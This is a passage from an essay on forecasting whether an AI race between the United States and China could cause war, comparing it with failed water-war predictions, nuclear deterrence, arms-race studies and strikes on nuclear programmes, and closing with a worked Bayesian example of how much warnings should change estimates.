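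Other people gain by playing the risk down. A chip maker that wants to sell to China would like governments to see the rivalry as mild. A laboratory that wants to avoid inspections has reason to say that it can build AGI safely. Some do best by stressing China's progress while playing down the risk that racing could start a war. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has called for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", according to Rendall and colleagues. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a similar message from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the technology industry and intelligence agencies insist that the country has to be first. The scenario is fiction, so it shows only what its writers expected these groups to say.

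Forecasters with a motive to exaggerate can still be accurate. In Todd's comparison, company leaders had perhaps the strongest financial reason to exaggerate AI's progress, but their forecasts were more accurate than those of the superforecasters, who had little to gain. The incentives are easy to find, but it is unclear how far they have distorted forecasts of war.

The table gives a verdict on each of the six explanations for the water failure.

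| Error in the water forecasts | Forecasts of AI-driven war | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimating the trend | Most people underestimated AI's progress, though its effect on national power is uncertain | Absent |
| Overlooking ways to cope | Some forecasters assume a lead that rivals cannot copy | Present |
| Overlooking the cost of war | The main studies weigh it, including nuclear retaliation | Absent |
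| Generalising from a few tense cases | Most forecasts cover one rivalry, with selective examples from history | Unclear |
| Treating tension as a step to war | Common in speeches and headlines, rarer in research | Present |
| Gaining from alarm | Strong motives to alarm and to reassure, with unknown effects | Unclear |

### Where the comparison with water fails

Two countries can divide a river by volume, and one can pay the other for a larger share. AI is in one way easier to share, because copying a model leaves the original intact. But two countries cannot both be ahead in AI. If being first brought a lasting military advantage, a government that accepted second place might have no later chance to recover, whereas a country that signs a bad water treaty can usually survive and renegotiate.

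Water supplies also change slowly and visibly. A large dam takes years to build, and a gauge can measure how much water crosses a border. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. Two governments could therefore look at the same AI race and each expect to win a war.

Rivers also have treaties, some of them more than a century old. AI has very few agreements, such as the 2024 statement by the American and Chinese presidents about human control of nuclear weapons. In the Kreps collection, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why more will be hard to reach. Civilian and military AI are often the same, so inspectors could verify limits on military AI only by examining a country's commercial and military secrets, a problem they call arms control's "dead zone". They suggest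 that leading states and companies form a cartel that would require military AI to be recognisably different from civilian AI, for example through special hardware or watermarks.

Brundage is more hopeful about inspection because advanced AI needs huge numbers of chips from a few suppliers, and large data centres are hard to hide. He admits that knowing where the chips are does not reveal what they are used for. He proposes making owners of computing power account for how they use it, so that only a small amount of unexplained "dark compute" remains.

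Many rivers without a treaty have also stayed peaceful, so the shortage of AI treaties may matter less than it seems. But those rivers had other protections, because war was a poor way to get water and the balance of power rarely changed quickly.

AI can also change who would win a war, which water rarely does. Geist and Lohn's paper gives the example of an AI system that finds an enemy's nuclear launchers. Such a system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing", as quoted in Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018). Geist and Lohn thought a system that almost worked might be even more dangerous than one that worked.

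AI weapons could occasionally make leaders more cautious. Fearon suggests that if both sides can hack each other's armed forces, neither will be sure its own equipment will work, which makes starting a war riskier. Rendall and colleagues worry about an army that has been hacked without knowing it and so enters a confrontation overconfident. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether commanders suspect they have been hacked.

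Most of these differences make AI more dangerous than water, but they matter much less if governments do not believe that anyone can gain a decisive lead. According to Mazarr, most reports on official thinking in China say that experts there expect a gradual contest, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model, and see no moment of severe disadvantage approaching. Mazarr also sees no sign that either country is acting as though such a moment were near.

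This reply is strong for now, and it has no equivalent for water, because a government cannot easily disbelieve a drought. But beliefs can change much faster than rainfall. A government that dismissed superintelligence one year might panic the next, after a rival's breakthrough, and would have had little time to prepare a peaceful response.

### Other records to compare AI with

Water wars are only one reference class for AI. Warnings of nuclear war are another, and they have not come true either. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Adding half an event to that count of zero, as for water wars, gives an estimated chance of such use of about 6% per decade.

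Warnings of nuclear war have tracked the danger poorly. According to AI Frontiers, the Doomsday Clock stood at 12 minutes to midnight after the Cuban missile crisis and at 85 seconds in 2026. Few historians would say the world was safer in October 1962 than it is now. But luck also helped prevent a nuclear war. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for an attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm. Rendall and colleagues think that nuclear deterrence is almost certain to fail eventually. If the chance of failure were 6% per decade, it would be about 46% over a century.

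Arms races have a more worrying record, although researchers disagree about it. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace studied 99 serious disputes between major powers. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that happened during an arms race, but only three of the other 71. Critics objected that he had counted the world wars repeatedly, once for each pair of countries. In 1983 Paul Diehl combined such cases and measured arms build-ups differently, and found that only a quarter of the disputes during arms races led to war. Even that figure may not show that arms races cause wars, because governments also buy weapons when they already expect to fight.

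Attacks on nuclear programmes are probably the closest match to the forecasts about AGI. Roughly twenty countries, depending on the list, have seriously pursued nuclear weapons. Three of them (about 15%), Iraq, Syria and Iran, suffered air strikes meant to stop them. The strikes on Iraq and Syria were single raids, while those on Iran were part of a twelve-day war. No country has gone to war to stop another that already had nuclear weapons from building more.

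| Reference class | Record | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Water wars since 1949 | None in 78 years | About 6% per decade |
| Nuclear weapons used in war since 1945 | None in 81 years | About 6% per decade |
| War after a serious dispute during an arms race, Wallace | 23 of 28 | 82% per dispute |
| War after a serious dispute during an arms race, Diehl | A quarter | 25% per dispute |
| Air strikes to stop a nuclear programme | 3 of about 20 countries | 15% per programme |
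| War to stop a nuclear-armed rival's programme | None | No useful rate |

These rates measure different things, so a forecaster should not average them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a serious dispute between the United States and China in the next decade is 30%. Wallace's count would then imply about a 25% chance of war (0.3 × 0.82), and Diehl's about 7.5%. A forecaster who started from the rate of wars against nuclear-armed rivals' programmes would give a still lower estimate.

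The last class in the table seems the best starting point for estimating the chance that the United States or China openly attacks the other's AI, because both countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The estimate should be somewhat above zero, since no earlier weapons programme offered the kind of lead some people expect from AGI. The estimate for secret sabotage should be much higher. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment equipment without starting a war.

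### How much a warning should change an estimate

A warning is useful evidence only if people give it more often when the danger is real than when it is not. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI-driven war in some period at 5%, then reads an expert's warning. If such warnings appear 90% of the time when a war is coming and 60% of the time when one is not, the warning should raise that estimate only to about 7%. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI.

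Out of 1,000 such situations, a war would be coming in 50, and warnings would appear in 45 of those. No war would be coming in the other 950, but warnings would appear in 570 of them. So 45 of the 615 warnings would be correct, and a warning should raise the reader's estimate from 5% to only about 7%. If warnings appeared in only 10% of the situations where no war was coming, a warning would raise the estimate to about 32%.

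The record of water-wars predictions suggests that false warnings are common. It also shows why counting warnings can mislead, since many of the famous water quotations were copies. A second, independent warning would raise the estimate from 7% to about 11%, but a copy of the first should leave it unchanged.

Reassurance can be weak evidence for the same reason. If experts offered it 90% of the time when no war was coming and 60% of the time when one was, hearing it would lower a 5% estimate of the chance of war only to about 3%.

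In this example, even an unreliable warning does not bring the estimate below the original 5%. A poor record of warnings makes the next one less informative, but it does not refute the mechanism the warning describes, which here is the commitment problem. To judge whether that problem could lead to a war over AI, a forecaster needs evidence about the mechanism itself, such as how long a lead would last, whether leaders believe in it and whether an attack could end it. Such evidence can change an estimate far more than another warning. If a forecaster learned something ten times more likely to be true when a war was coming than when one was not, the 5% would rise to about 34%.
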